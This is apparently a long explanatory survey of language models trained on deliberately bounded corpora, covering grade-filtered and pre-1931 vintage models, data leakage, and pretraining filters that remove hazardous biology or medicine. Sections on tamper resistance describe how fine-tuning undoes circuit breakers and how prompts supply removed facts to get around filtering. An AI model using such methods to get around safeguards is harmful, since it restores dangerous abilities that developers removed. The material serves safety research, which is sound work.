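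The result also depends on generous assumptions. The right language must be on the list, the program must be able to check whether any string belongs to any candidate language, and there is no limit on how many examples it may need. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2025) find in *Language Generation* that even some simple families of languages can require more examples than any computable limit. The theorem shows that a program can produce valid text beyond its examples without statistical patterns in the data or knowledge of the exact rules, but it doesn't describe how language models are trained.

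### Valid sentences that nobody wants

In Kleinberg and Mullainathan's game, "You are a fat pig" is an acceptable answer because it is valid English. *Safe Language Generation in the Limit* (Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos, 2026) changes the game so that some valid strings are forbidden. The opponent picks two languages, which may overlap: one that the program should imitate and one that is harmful. The opponent then reveals labeled strings from both. The program has to produce new strings that belong to the first language and not to the harmful one. If there are only finitely many such strings, it must eventually output a special symbol instead.

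They proved that no program can win this version for every choice of lists, even though it gets labeled examples of what to avoid. One difficulty is that the program can't assume a string is safe just because it came from the right language. "You are a fat pig" may first appear as a line from a farmyard story and only much later as an example of an insult.

The proof shows that a program able to win this game could also solve Gold's problem of identifying a language from examples. Suppose we give the program one language to imitate and treat a second as harmful. If the program can find nothing safe to write, the first language must lie entirely inside the second. We could use this test to order the candidate languages that fit the examples, putting smaller ones before the larger ones that contain them. The right language would eventually come first. Gold showed that identifying the language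 is impossible in general, so winning the safe version of the game must be impossible too.

This is weaker evidence against safe storytelling than it may seem, because the opponent can choose the worst possible languages and order, and much of the difficulty is in recognizing when no safe strings are left. Anastasopoulos and colleagues show that the game becomes winnable if every possible pair of languages leaves infinitely many safe strings. Stories plausibly meet this condition, because under any sensible definition of harm there will always be more harmless stories to tell. The researchers also say that they don't mean to invalidate practical work on safety.

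Even when success is possible, the program may produce harmful strings for an unknown length of time before all its outputs are correct. It also relies on examples from the harmful language. A curated corpus of children's books has no examples labeled as harmful, so the model would have to get them from another source, such as the rejected replies in post-training.

### One bad reply in 100,000

The builder of a product on sale doesn't have unlimited time to improve it, so they need to know how often it fails now. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as bounding the probability that a model gives a harmful response to a particular prompt. A person or another program labels each response as harmful or harmless. Once a response becomes harmful, it stays harmful whatever follows, so a cruel remark counts even if the model apologizes in the next sentence.

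Suppose a children's model gives a bad reply once in 100,000 replies. In a million conversations with one reply each, the expected number of bad replies is:

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10

If the replies are independent, the chance that none of the million is bad is about 1 in 22,000. Real conversations are longer, and with 20 replies each, a million conversations would produce about 200 bad replies.

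A builder could easily miss a failure this rare. A test of 10,000 replies has a 90 percent chance of containing no bad ones. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the builder would need to check about 300,000. The test conversations would also have to resemble those children will have with the model, including the long conversations and games of make-believe in which the AI toys' safeguards failed.

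## What do models with a known boundary do beyond it?

Most developers can't say exactly what is in their training text, so they can't easily tell whether a model worked out a correct answer or remembered it. Bounded models make this easier to check. LittleLearner was trained on text limited by school grade, and vintage models are trained only on text from before a chosen date. Researchers can then ask LittleLearner about algebra, or a vintage model about the Second World War, which their corpora were meant to leave out.

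### Filtering the web down to fifth grade

LittleLearner's corpus comes from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of almost seven billion samples of educational web text. Li and colleagues filtered it in five stages:

1. Using ratings of the age at which people learn each English word, they discarded any sample in which more than 5 percent of the words had a rating above 12.
2. A fast classifier sorted the rest by school grade.
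3. A slower and more accurate classifier checked the 266 million samples on which the first two stages agreed.
4. A search for mathematical notation, such as exponents and square roots, removed another 0.1 percent.
5. The remaining text was still more than they needed, so they left out samples containing words that are much more common in advanced material.

Both classifiers learned from samples that Google's Gemini model had labeled. Having Gemini label the whole collection would have cost about $46 million.

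The researchers preferred losing suitable text to keeping unsuitable text. Of 460 passages from textbooks and recommended school reading, the filter removed everything above Grade 5, but also about 65 percent of the elementary passages, mostly the longer and more difficult ones. It also discarded a web article about small children who push Lego bricks up their noses, though many ten-year-olds could follow it.

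In an independent check on 6,000 passages written for Grades 6 to 10, the filter kept 2.48 percent, or about 150. Half of these were stray text from web pages and a quarter were simple stories. Only three of the kept passages, or 0.05 percent of the 6,000, contained concepts that were clearly too advanced, such as negative temperatures and the exterior angles of polygons.

That 0.05 percent is a share of the advanced passages in the test, not of the finished corpus. The researchers also searched the corpus for 126 technical phrases, such as "kinetic energy" and "Pythagorean theorem", and found at least one in 0.09 percent of the passages. If those passages are of average length, they contain about 79 million tokens, more than the whole KidLM corpus. A passage that mentions kinetic energy doesn't necessarily explain it, but an advanced passage could also contain none of the 126 phrases. The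 filter is very good compared with those described earlier, but it probably still let through a fair amount of advanced text.

In the last stage of pretraining, 9 percent of the text also came from a general model, Gemini, which had rewritten it to fit the elementary curriculum.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a second model with the same design, size and procedure on unfiltered text from FineWeb-Edu. Differences between LittleLearner and this second model should therefore come from the filtering.

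### Science and mathematics by grade

LittleLearner did well on science questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* when the answer belonged to the elementary curriculum and much worse when it didn't. The twin did about equally well on both groups.

The mathematics results changed more gradually. The researchers generated problems that match American school standards and let each model try every problem up to 1,024 times. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. Up to Grade 3, LittleLearner solved essentially every problem its twin could, and it stayed close through Grade 6. By Grade 8 it was far behind, solving fewer than half as many problems as its twin according to the paper's main text, but about two thirds as many according to the appendix.

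The elementary and advanced problems had almost the same reading level, so harder wording does not explain the drop. Both models gained little after about 100 tries, so more attempts wouldn't have helped much, and Li and colleagues conclude that LittleLearner had no hidden ability left to bring out. Counting one success in 1,024 tries as solving a problem is generous, since some of those successes may be luck. A person who can't recognize the correct answer also couldn't pick it out from the others.

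School grades were only a rough guide to how hard problems were for LittleLearner. The researchers dropped one group of Grade 6 problems because it needed only Grade 3 subtraction, such as working out how many grapes a farmer has left after selling 78 of 414. LittleLearner was also better at dividing by two-digit numbers than by one-digit numbers, although children learn these in the opposite order. Li and colleagues warn against treating it as a digital 12-year-old. A model trained on a corpus that stops at Grade 5 gets worse beyond that grade, but its abilities don't match those of a child who has finished it.

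### Three attempts to move the boundary

Li and colleagues tried three ways of improving LittleLearner's mathematics without starting again on a broader corpus.

The researchers first varied LittleLearner's size, training versions with 0.6, 1.3 and 5 billion parameters. The smallest beat its twin on elementary problems, perhaps because its few parameters didn't also have to encode algebra or calculus. Larger versions did much better on elementary problems and somewhat better in Grades 6 and 7, where many problems still rely on elementary arithmetic. In Grade 8, size made almost no difference.

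In post-training, the model was trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers to problems. One version used only elementary problems for the reinforcement learning, and another used problems from all grades. Both improved at elementary mathematics, but neither improved much beyond it, and the all-grades version did no better than the other. An otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data gained considerably more from the same reinforcement learning.

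The choice of practice problems may partly explain this. The researchers kept selecting problems that the model could already solve between 1 and 15 times in 16 attempts, because a model earns no reward from a problem it never solves. That was sensible, but it probably removed most of the problems that were truly new to LittleLearner. The result suggests that practice with rewards can't create a skill from nothing, but LittleLearner might still learn algebra if its corpus were extended with a few thousand algebra textbooks.

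The third method was to put three solved examples in the prompt. The researchers tried this on a version of LittleLearner that had trained on worked examples:

| Examples in the prompt | Elementary problems solved | More advanced problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Solutions explained in sentences | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Solutions as bare equations | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers without any working | 9.2% | 0.2% |

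LittleLearner imitated the form of the examples without learning the method. When the examples showed only answers, its average reply shrank from 352 characters to 41, and it lost most of its accuracy because it no longer worked through the steps. Explaining the method in the prompt had no effect.

Li and colleagues caution that five billion parameters may be too few for strong in-context learning, which can be more pronounced in the largest models. A much larger model with a known boundary might learn more from its prompt.

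### Wrong answers instead of no answers

When Li and colleagues asked LittleLearner about subjects outside its corpus, it made up answers. It described Schrödinger's cat as having two faces, DNA as instructions for how we will look when we get old, and E = mc² as both a mathematical constant and a famous character from Star Wars. The unfiltered twin answered all three questions correctly, so the filtering very likely caused these errors.

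Weak abilities and invented answers beyond the boundary both follow from the same lack of knowledge. Some continuation of "Schrödinger's cat is a" is always the most likely, and LittleLearner had trained on many sentences that explain what an animal is like, so it wrote another one. A fluent falsehood and a blank answer both get no points on a test of ability, so the builder can't tell from a low score which of the two a child will get.

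Filtering the training data can make a model safer on some questions and less reliable on others. If someone asks for a nerve agent and the model invents a recipe that can't work, the gap in its training data has prevented the harm. If a child asks what DNA is and the model invents an answer, it misinforms a child who is unlikely to notice the error.

These answers came from the pretrained version of LittleLearner, so post-training might still teach it to decline such questions. Li and colleagues suggest that their model is well suited to studying this, because they know which subjects are missing from its corpus.

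### A model from 1930 writes Python

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford presented a vintage model with 13 billion parameters in *Introducing talkie* (April 2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that cutoff because American copyright on works from 1930 had just expired.

Modern programming languages did not exist in 1930, so Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn to write Python from examples. They gave a standard set of short programming problems to vintage models of several sizes and to modern models with the same designs. Each prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions, and each model had 100 tries at every problem.

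The vintage models improved slowly with size but did far worse than the modern ones, which were trained on web text containing a great deal of code. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two numbers, or a slightly altered copy of an example in the prompt. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the decoding function. It copied the first function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

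Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. That may be right, since people used ciphers long before 1930 and the corpus surely discusses them. But a model that writes 100 slightly different copies of a function could also produce the one with a minus sign by luck.

Beyond its boundary, LittleLearner gained nothing from examples, while the vintage models gained a little. The difference is smaller than it looks, because the Python test counted a problem as solved if any of 100 tries succeeded, whereas LittleLearner's scores with examples were averages over its answers. The prompts also already contained nearly all of each successful Python program. Larger versions of LittleLearner likewise did better in Grades 6 and 7, where the problems shared most of their steps with elementary ones. Both LittleLearner and the vintage models managed tasks just beyond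 the boundary that needed only a small change to something familiar, and mostly failed at tasks further away.

The effect of talkie's boundary is harder to isolate. Levine and colleagues trained a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of computing, but its text came from different sources. The modern twin did better on average. Leaving out questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on basic language and arithmetic.

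Scanning errors probably account for some of the rest, because software transcribed all of talkie's corpus from scanned pages. In a separate experiment, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on such transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent.

### How later events get into an old corpus

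When asked who was president of the United States in 1936, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed several of his New Deal laws, although its corpus was meant to end before he took office. *Introducing talkie* attributes this answer to an earlier model with seven billion parameters in the text, but to the final model with 13 billion in a caption.

Levine and colleagues say that the final version does have knowledge of this kind, including about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) report in *A Language Model from 1913* that the same model's chat version dated the start of the New Deal to 1933 in one of their runs.

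The talkie team had used a classifier to remove documents with anachronistic phrases, but some evidently got through. The team mentions misdated modern documents and old books with recent introductions or footnotes as likely sources. Newer scanning software can also add later facts, because it uses a modern language model to fill in unclear words.

The corpus wasn't public when the model came out, so outsiders couldn't search it for the source of the Roosevelt answer. Willison (2026), a programmer who covered the release on his blog, noted that all of the text was out of copyright and hoped the team would publish it.

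Luo and colleagues traced some leaks of post-1913 information in their vintage model, TypewriterLM. They trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913, nearly all from books in Harvard's library. Its output still included the statement that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918, and an earlier version generated a description of the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

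The researchers found likely sources for both in long-running publications. A library catalog may list a volume of a journal or yearly report under the year the series began instead of the year the volume appeared. A series on American mineral resources had started in 1882, so a volume that described the new Czechoslovak republic passed the date filter. The journal of the House of Representatives dates from 1789, so a volume that mentioned the Civil Rights Act also got through.

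Two newer projects had similar problems in other languages. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, describes a model of Classical Chinese with just under one billion parameters, whose training text was meant to stop at 1840. Because the source collections gave no publication dates, Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method placed the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting corpus contained very little text from after 1644 but included scattered text from the twentieth century. When Liu gave the first model a list of emperors' reigns up to the one current in 1840, it continued with the next reign, which began after 1840.

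Liu then rebuilt the corpus. A general language model judged most of the books by their titles and opening lines, and a program deleted paragraphs that contained certain later names. A search for those names afterwards found almost none, which confirmed only that the program had worked. A search for other signs of later text found at least four whole books written after 1840 and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor.

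In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish published between 1800 and 1918 and trained models of 47 to 349 million parameters on them. He searched for modern words, but had to check whether each one belonged to the period. "Stalin" appeared as a surname in the press of 1914, and a satirical story from 1905 was set in 1953. Scanning software had also misread the year 1289 in an encyclopedia as 1989.

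Modern translations of old books were a bigger problem, because the library that supplied them filed each one under the period of the original. Kocur estimates that later text from this library makes up 0.04 to 0.38 percent of the corpus, or roughly 1 to 12 million words.

### Why a clean test may show little

Luo and colleagues also measured leakage by questioning the models. They took historical events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025, kept the 1,744 that a modern model could describe and date correctly, and asked each vintage model about them. The same modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information that wasn't already in the question. Under a stricter standard, the answer also had to give the right year.

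The table gives the results under the looser standard, which would catch more leaks:

| Model | Corpus ends | Knew earlier events | Knew later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| talkie, pretrained only | 1930 | 8.8% | 0.3% |
| TypewriterLM, larger chat set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

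TimeCapsuleLLM appears to have the cleanest corpus, but it also knew almost nothing about the events it was supposed to know. A model can reveal a leak only if the later event is in its corpus and it can recall the event when asked:

expected leakage ≈ (share of later events in the corpus) × (chance of recalling an event in the corpus)

Suppose a tenth of the 1,350 later events had slipped into TimeCapsuleLLM's corpus, and the model recalled them as rarely as it recalls earlier events. On average, the test would detect 0.7 of them, and about half the time it would detect none. A perfect score therefore does little to rule out a badly contaminated corpus. Luo and colleagues likewise argue that leakage tests require a model that can recall earlier events.

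The two versions of talkie share a pretraining corpus, but the chat version showed knowledge of about nine events from after the corpus ends, and the pretrained version about three. The chat version is much better at answering questions, which may explain most of the difference. Its post-training could also have added some modern knowledge, and the numbers are too small to separate the two explanations.

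Another test measures how well a model predicts accounts of events from different years, without asking it questions. It uses the same loss as pretraining, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. Both talkie and TypewriterLM had higher loss on events that happened after their corpus ended. This shows that most later text is missing from the corpus, but it doesn't rule out a few leaked books, which would hardly affect the average.

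Liu's results show that this kind of test can miss late text in a training corpus. Relative to a modern model, the rebuilt Chinese model had 38 percent more difficulty with events after 1840 than with events up to 1820, while other modern models showed almost no such difference. This suggests a real boundary, but none of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late books and notes that the search of the corpus had found. The difficulty also rose gradually from a low point in the 1770s, without a jump at 1840, and the main court records in the corpus end in 1820. The test can detect which sources a model trained on, but it can't identify the exact year its knowledge stops.

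The same reasoning applies to a children's model. If a small one gives no sensible answers to a hundred questions about sex and drugs, the corpus may be clean, or the model may be too weak to use any such material that leaked in. In the second case, a larger model trained on the same text might answer some of the questions.

### Modern habits from post-training

Talkie's builders also had to train it to converse without teaching it modern ideas. They took their first examples from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge talkie's answers, and trained talkie to give answers like the better ones. Its average rating for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and another Claude model.

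Training with the modern judge led the seven-billion-parameter version of talkie to answer in "listicles", the numbered lists common on modern websites. The judge rated talkie's answers but supplied no text for it to copy, so feedback on a model's own answers can carry a style across the boundary. Levine and colleagues hope to use vintage models as judges eventually.

Luo and colleagues tried a stricter method for TypewriterLM. They based every example response on a passage from a historical document. A program rejected any response containing a word not in the passage, apart from common words such as "the" and "this", but allowed for different word endings and scanning errors. Any number in the response also had to appear in the passage. For example, a response based on a chapter about beekeeping could use the word "ecosystem" only if the chapter did.

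A modern model, Claude Opus, wrote the matching questions for the first 1,000 responses, and people checked them for anachronisms. TypewriterLM then learned from these examples to write questions itself, producing almost 288,000 more pairs.

This keeps modern vocabulary out of the responses, but not necessarily modern ideas. The word check alone would not have caught "All the empires of Europe will fall in a great war", because every word in it was already in use by 1913. Such a sentence was still unlikely to appear, since each response had to stay close to an old passage.

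It is unclear how much the method reduces quality. TypewriterLM's two chat versions won 46.5 and 42 percent of their head-to-head comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model whose builder had used responses written freely by modern models. Talkie's chat version showed far more knowledge of history than either of them, but it is also larger than TypewriterLM and was trained on almost five times as much text.

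### Sounding like the past

Training only on old text does not guarantee that a model can write convincingly as someone from the past. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability with 866 questions based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930. A question might ask for a reply that an Indian historian could have written in 1922, or for a sentence missing from an old book. The results depended heavily on how the researchers scored the models.

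When they measured which of several ready-made answers a model considered most probable, talkie did best among the models they could test this way. It preferred the authentic missing text 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for its modern twin. When the models had to write their own answers, general models were far ahead. These scores are out of 100:

| Model | Filling in missing text | Writing in a given role | Knowledge and reasoning |
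|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

GPT-6 Astra was also better than talkie at matching the style of a particular date. A program that estimates when a text was written dated GPT-6 Astra's answers an average of four years from the requested date, compared with almost 13 years for talkie's. Underwood and colleagues point out that training on a corpus covering a century doesn't teach a model to tell one decade from another. They also find that general models still exaggerate period style, for instance by filling the dialogue of nineteenth-century characters with "thee" and "thou".

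So a general model can imitate a bounded one better than the bounded one performs the same role. But the imitation gives no assurance about what the model can do. GPT-6 Astra still has its knowledge of modern chemistry while it writes as a Victorian, and a user may be able to get it to drop the role. Likewise, a toy can sound like a picture book in a chat even if the model inside learned from much more than picture books.

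Text from the past also contains the prejudices of its time. Levine and colleagues warn that talkie reflects the values of its sources and can produce offensive output, and Luo and colleagues say the same of TypewriterLM. Kocur warns more specifically that his Polish models reproduce antisemitic statements. None of them reports how often this happens.

Such output belongs to the period the builders set out to include and isn't the result of a leak, so even a perfect date filter would leave all of it in place. To keep it out, the builders would have to select texts by content as well as by date, and the model would then give a less accurate picture of the period.

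## Does removing a subject from the data remove the ability?

LittleLearner's builders left out nearly everything that schools teach after Grade 5. Developers of general assistants usually want a model that can discuss almost any subject except a few dangerous ones. If they run the model on their own computers, they can screen what users type and what the model writes. They lose that control when they release an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and change. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Deep Ignorance* that a few hundred steps of further training can undo earlier safeguards on such models. They therefore tried leaving a subject out of pretraining, reasoning that nobody can bring out knowledge a model never acquired.

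### Leaving hazardous biology out of a web corpus

The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, mostly from web pages. They trained one model on unfiltered text and tried to remove text related to biological weapons from the training data for the others. So they could publish their work, they used relevant but fairly harmless biology as a stand-in.

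Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from about 15,000 relevant scientific papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus without further checks, as about 92 percent of the web pages did. In the second stage, a trained classifier judges the remaining documents. A page telling people to cover their coughs might use enough of the listed terms to reach the classifier, which should let it through. Building and running both stages took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train a model.

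The researchers also tried removing every document that the word list flagged. This crude method caught 98 percent of the relevant documents in a test, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Their "strong" filter used only the list throughout training. Their "weak" filter did the same for the first 500 billion tokens, then added the classifier for the last 50 billion, which contained more scientific text.

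They measured hazardous knowledge with a public four-choice test. A model can score 46 percent on the original test by always choosing the longest answer, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side, and they recorded which answer it assigned the highest probability. Guessing would score about 25 percent on either version.

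| Model | Hazardous biology, choices shown | Hazardous biology, choices hidden | General knowledge | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

With the choices hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the choices shown, the weak filter only halved the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, from 18 points to 9. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at multiple-choice tests, but the filtered models may also have kept some of the knowledge.

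The filters did little damage to the model's ability in other subjects, even though the word list removed more than 8 percent of the documents. EleutherAI, which led the study, concludes in a shorter account, *Deep Ignorance*, that removing too little is probably a more common problem than removing too much.

Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of hazardous biology. The researchers stopped training once it scored about 50 percent on the original test and used the rest of their computing budget for the filtering experiments. A stronger model would have more knowledge to lose, but it might also learn more from the documents a filter misses.

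### Putting the knowledge back

Someone who downloads a filtered model can try to teach it the missing subject. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning their models on about 300 million tokens of expert-selected scientific papers. The questions in the hazardous-biology test came from the same papers, so the training data was nearly ideal for an attacker. All the models improved, but the filtered ones still scored below the unfiltered model after 10,000 training steps.

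For comparison, the researchers took the unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when it processes the unwanted subject. This worked well at first, but a small amount of training on the papers brought the model's score back to about the unfiltered level. Even training on ordinary Wikipedia articles largely undid the safeguard, while the same training had no effect on the filtered models' scores. Circuit breaking hid the knowledge but left it in the parameters, whereas the filtered models had much less of it to recover.

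The 300 million tokens of fine-tuning that the filtered models resisted equal only about 0.05 percent of the text used in pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be harder to get. The expert-selected papers and accompanying tests, which also covered other subjects, cost more than $200,000 to assemble. Models fine-tuned on the removed documents that the classifier had rated most relevant learned less than they did from an equal amount of the experts' papers. EleutherAI describes the filter as tamper-resistant but doesn't expect it to withstand unlimited training on good data.

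The main weakness of filtering is that users can supply the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had a general model write 1,000 questions from summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the summaries, but they could still use the information when given it. With the relevant summary in the prompt, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model.

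An assistant that can search the web can look up what its builders removed from its training data. However, answering a question from a summary is much easier than learning a method. LittleLearner didn't get better at advanced mathematics when the prompt contained worked solutions. The test on summaries shows that a filtered model can find and repeat a hazardous fact, but not that it could use many papers to guide someone through a difficult project.

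Circuit breaking helped here because it disrupts a model's processing of the subject even when the facts are in the prompt. A filtered model with circuit breaking separately resisted fine-tuning and prompts that contained the facts. No model resisted both attacks together. Fine-tuning removed the circuit breaking, and the prompt then supplied the facts.

EleutherAI suggests that companies running closed models could make use of this weakness. A company could leave hazardous biology out of the model's training data and store it in a separate database, which the model could consult only for vetted scientists.

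### Removing words instead of documents

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens to keep the useful parts of a document. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to remove it while keeping the closely related subject of biology.

Here is how three kinds of filtering treat the sentence "Grandpa fed the ducks, took his warfarin for atrial fibrillation and went to bed":

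1. In document filtering, a classifier gives the whole page a single score. If the score is above the threshold, the page disappears, including the ducks. If it is below, everything stays, including the warfarin.
2. In token masking, the model reads the whole sentence, but the training program ignores its prediction errors on the medical tokens. Training therefore never directly teaches the model to expect "warfarin" after "took his". The model can still use "warfarin" as a clue when it predicts later words.
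3. In token removal, the program also replaces the medical tokens with a placeholder. The model reads something like "Grandpa fed the ducks, took his ___ for ___ and went to bed", so it sees neither the drug nor the disease.

Token filtering requires a label for every token in the corpus, and the right label depends on context. "Virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. Rathi and Radford used a tool that breaks the internal activations of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, into thousands of separate features, and found 600 that respond to medical text. They labeled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the label to neighboring tokens that activated at least one, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not only "catheter".

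Labeling the entire corpus this way would have cost too much, so the researchers used the labels from a sample to train a much smaller classifier, which then labeled the rest. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a word to label it.

The models trained on text filtered to remove medical content had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Among models equally bad at predicting medical text, those trained with token filtering predicted biology text better than those trained with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, one from India and one from the United States. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores but had no noticeable effect on their scores in other sciences or the humanities.

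The models also answered common health questions in their own words, and another language model graded the answers. Token filtering made correct answers 10 times rarer according to the paper's main text, or up to 20 times rarer according to a caption. Document filtering had a weaker effect. Some of the filtered models' answers repeated one word over and over, while others were fluent but false, such as one that linked dry lips to cancer and heart disease. Like LittleLearner, these models often invented an answer when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

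### What a 7,000-fold slowdown means

For their largest models, Rathi and Radford report that token removal caused an "effective compute slowdown" of more than 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. Compute here means the total number of calculations used in training. The slowdown compares a filtered model with an unfiltered one that is equally good at predicting medical text:

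slowdown = compute used for the filtered model ÷ compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

If training the filtered model takes 700 hours, a slowdown of 7,000 means that a suitably small unfiltered model could reach the same medical loss on the same machines in six minutes. With a slowdown of 30, it would need about 23 hours.

The slowdown can also be expressed as a difference in model size. Rathi and Radford increased the training text in proportion to the number of parameters, so a model twice as large needed about four times as much compute. Dividing 1.8 billion parameters by the square root of 7,000 gives about 21 million, so the largest model trained with token removal predicts medical text roughly as well as an unfiltered model with 21 million parameters. The same calculation for document filtering gives about 330 million. By comparison, GPT-2 small, the early model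 that struggled to write coherent text, has about 125 million.

These figures are rough estimates. The largest model in the study used only about 870 times as much compute as the smallest, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the trend to models smaller than any the researchers trained. Token removal still clearly had a much larger effect than document filtering.

The slowdown grew with model size. Filtered models still got better at medicine as they got larger, but they improved less than unfiltered ones, so the gap widened. This is encouraging for developers of large models, though the largest in the study had only 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much more capable models, which could learn a subject from the few examples that a filter misses or that a search tool finds.

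A 7,000-fold slowdown also doesn't mean that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the missing knowledge. The attacker could concentrate on medical text instead of repeating the whole of pretraining. To compare the cost of doing this, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their largest models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. They also tested a model that had learned medicine and then gone through unlearning, a kind of post-training meant to remove specific knowledge. The filtered models needed more medical text than that model did:

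| Method | Medical text needed, compared with unlearning |
|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Token masking | 3 times as much |
| Token removal | 13 times as much |

Filtering became more effective with scale by one measure, but larger models also needed less medical text, relative to their pretraining, to recover the ability. This was true whichever method the researchers had used. Filtering's advantage over unlearning still grew, because unlearning became easier to undo at a faster rate.

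### Refusing questions about a missing subject

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model has to know about a dangerous subject to recognize and refuse questions about it. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, then tested them on health questions and ordinary requests that were not used in this training.

Only token removal improved the model's refusals. The model trained with it refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with token masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model, and the model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

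Rathi and Radford suggest that the model learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. After token removal, the model has hardly ever seen the word "fibrillation", so it can easily learn to refuse when the word appears. This would also explain why filtered models were worse at telling one branch of medicine from another. Developers could probably teach them to refuse all medical questions, but not to answer questions about the brain while refusing those about infections. The explanation wouldn't apply to an insult made of ordinary words, because those words stay familiar however carefully developers filter the corpus.

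Refusal training could also stop a filtered model from inventing answers about dry lips, and filtering would leave the model with little to reveal if a user got past the refusal.

### What AI companies do

Anthropic has tried filtering text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of its own models' training data. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, with the same number of training examples.

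Filtering lowered the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a 33 percent reduction, because they count only the part of the score above the 25 percent that guessing would earn:

(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on ordinary tests didn't fall significantly. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter achieved a 50 percent reduction when the choices were shown. But the two studies used different models and questions, so the comparison doesn't establish that one filter is better. Chen and colleagues left it to later work to test whether fine-tuning or prompts could bring the knowledge back.

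Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier can do well in testing and still make a poor filter, so a builder can't fully judge a filter without training a model on the filtered text. They tried six ways of detecting hazardous text. The most accurate used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they used it to double-check documents that a cheaper classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting text had slightly more knowledge of the hazardous subjects than models trained on unfiltered text. The cheaper classifier worked better alone. The classifiers had been tested on documents written by a language model, and Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages were too different from these.

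Companies disclose little about the data filters they use. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had filtered harmful content from the pretraining data of an open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune (2025) that the large companies are "incredibly secretive" about pretraining, partly because of competition and copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found that no leading developer had explained exactly what it removed, how much it removed, or how well the filter worked.

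More recent documents are no more specific. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, has a section on training data that mentions filtering only in general terms and gives the reduction of personal information as an example. In a separate summary required by European law, OpenAI puts the training text at more than 10 trillion tokens, "curated and filtered for quality and safety". On its website, Anthropic mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods" for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) is clearer about what hasn't been done yet. It says Beam's developers removed sexual and other unsuitable content along with some personal data, but plan to add filters tailored to individual harms later.

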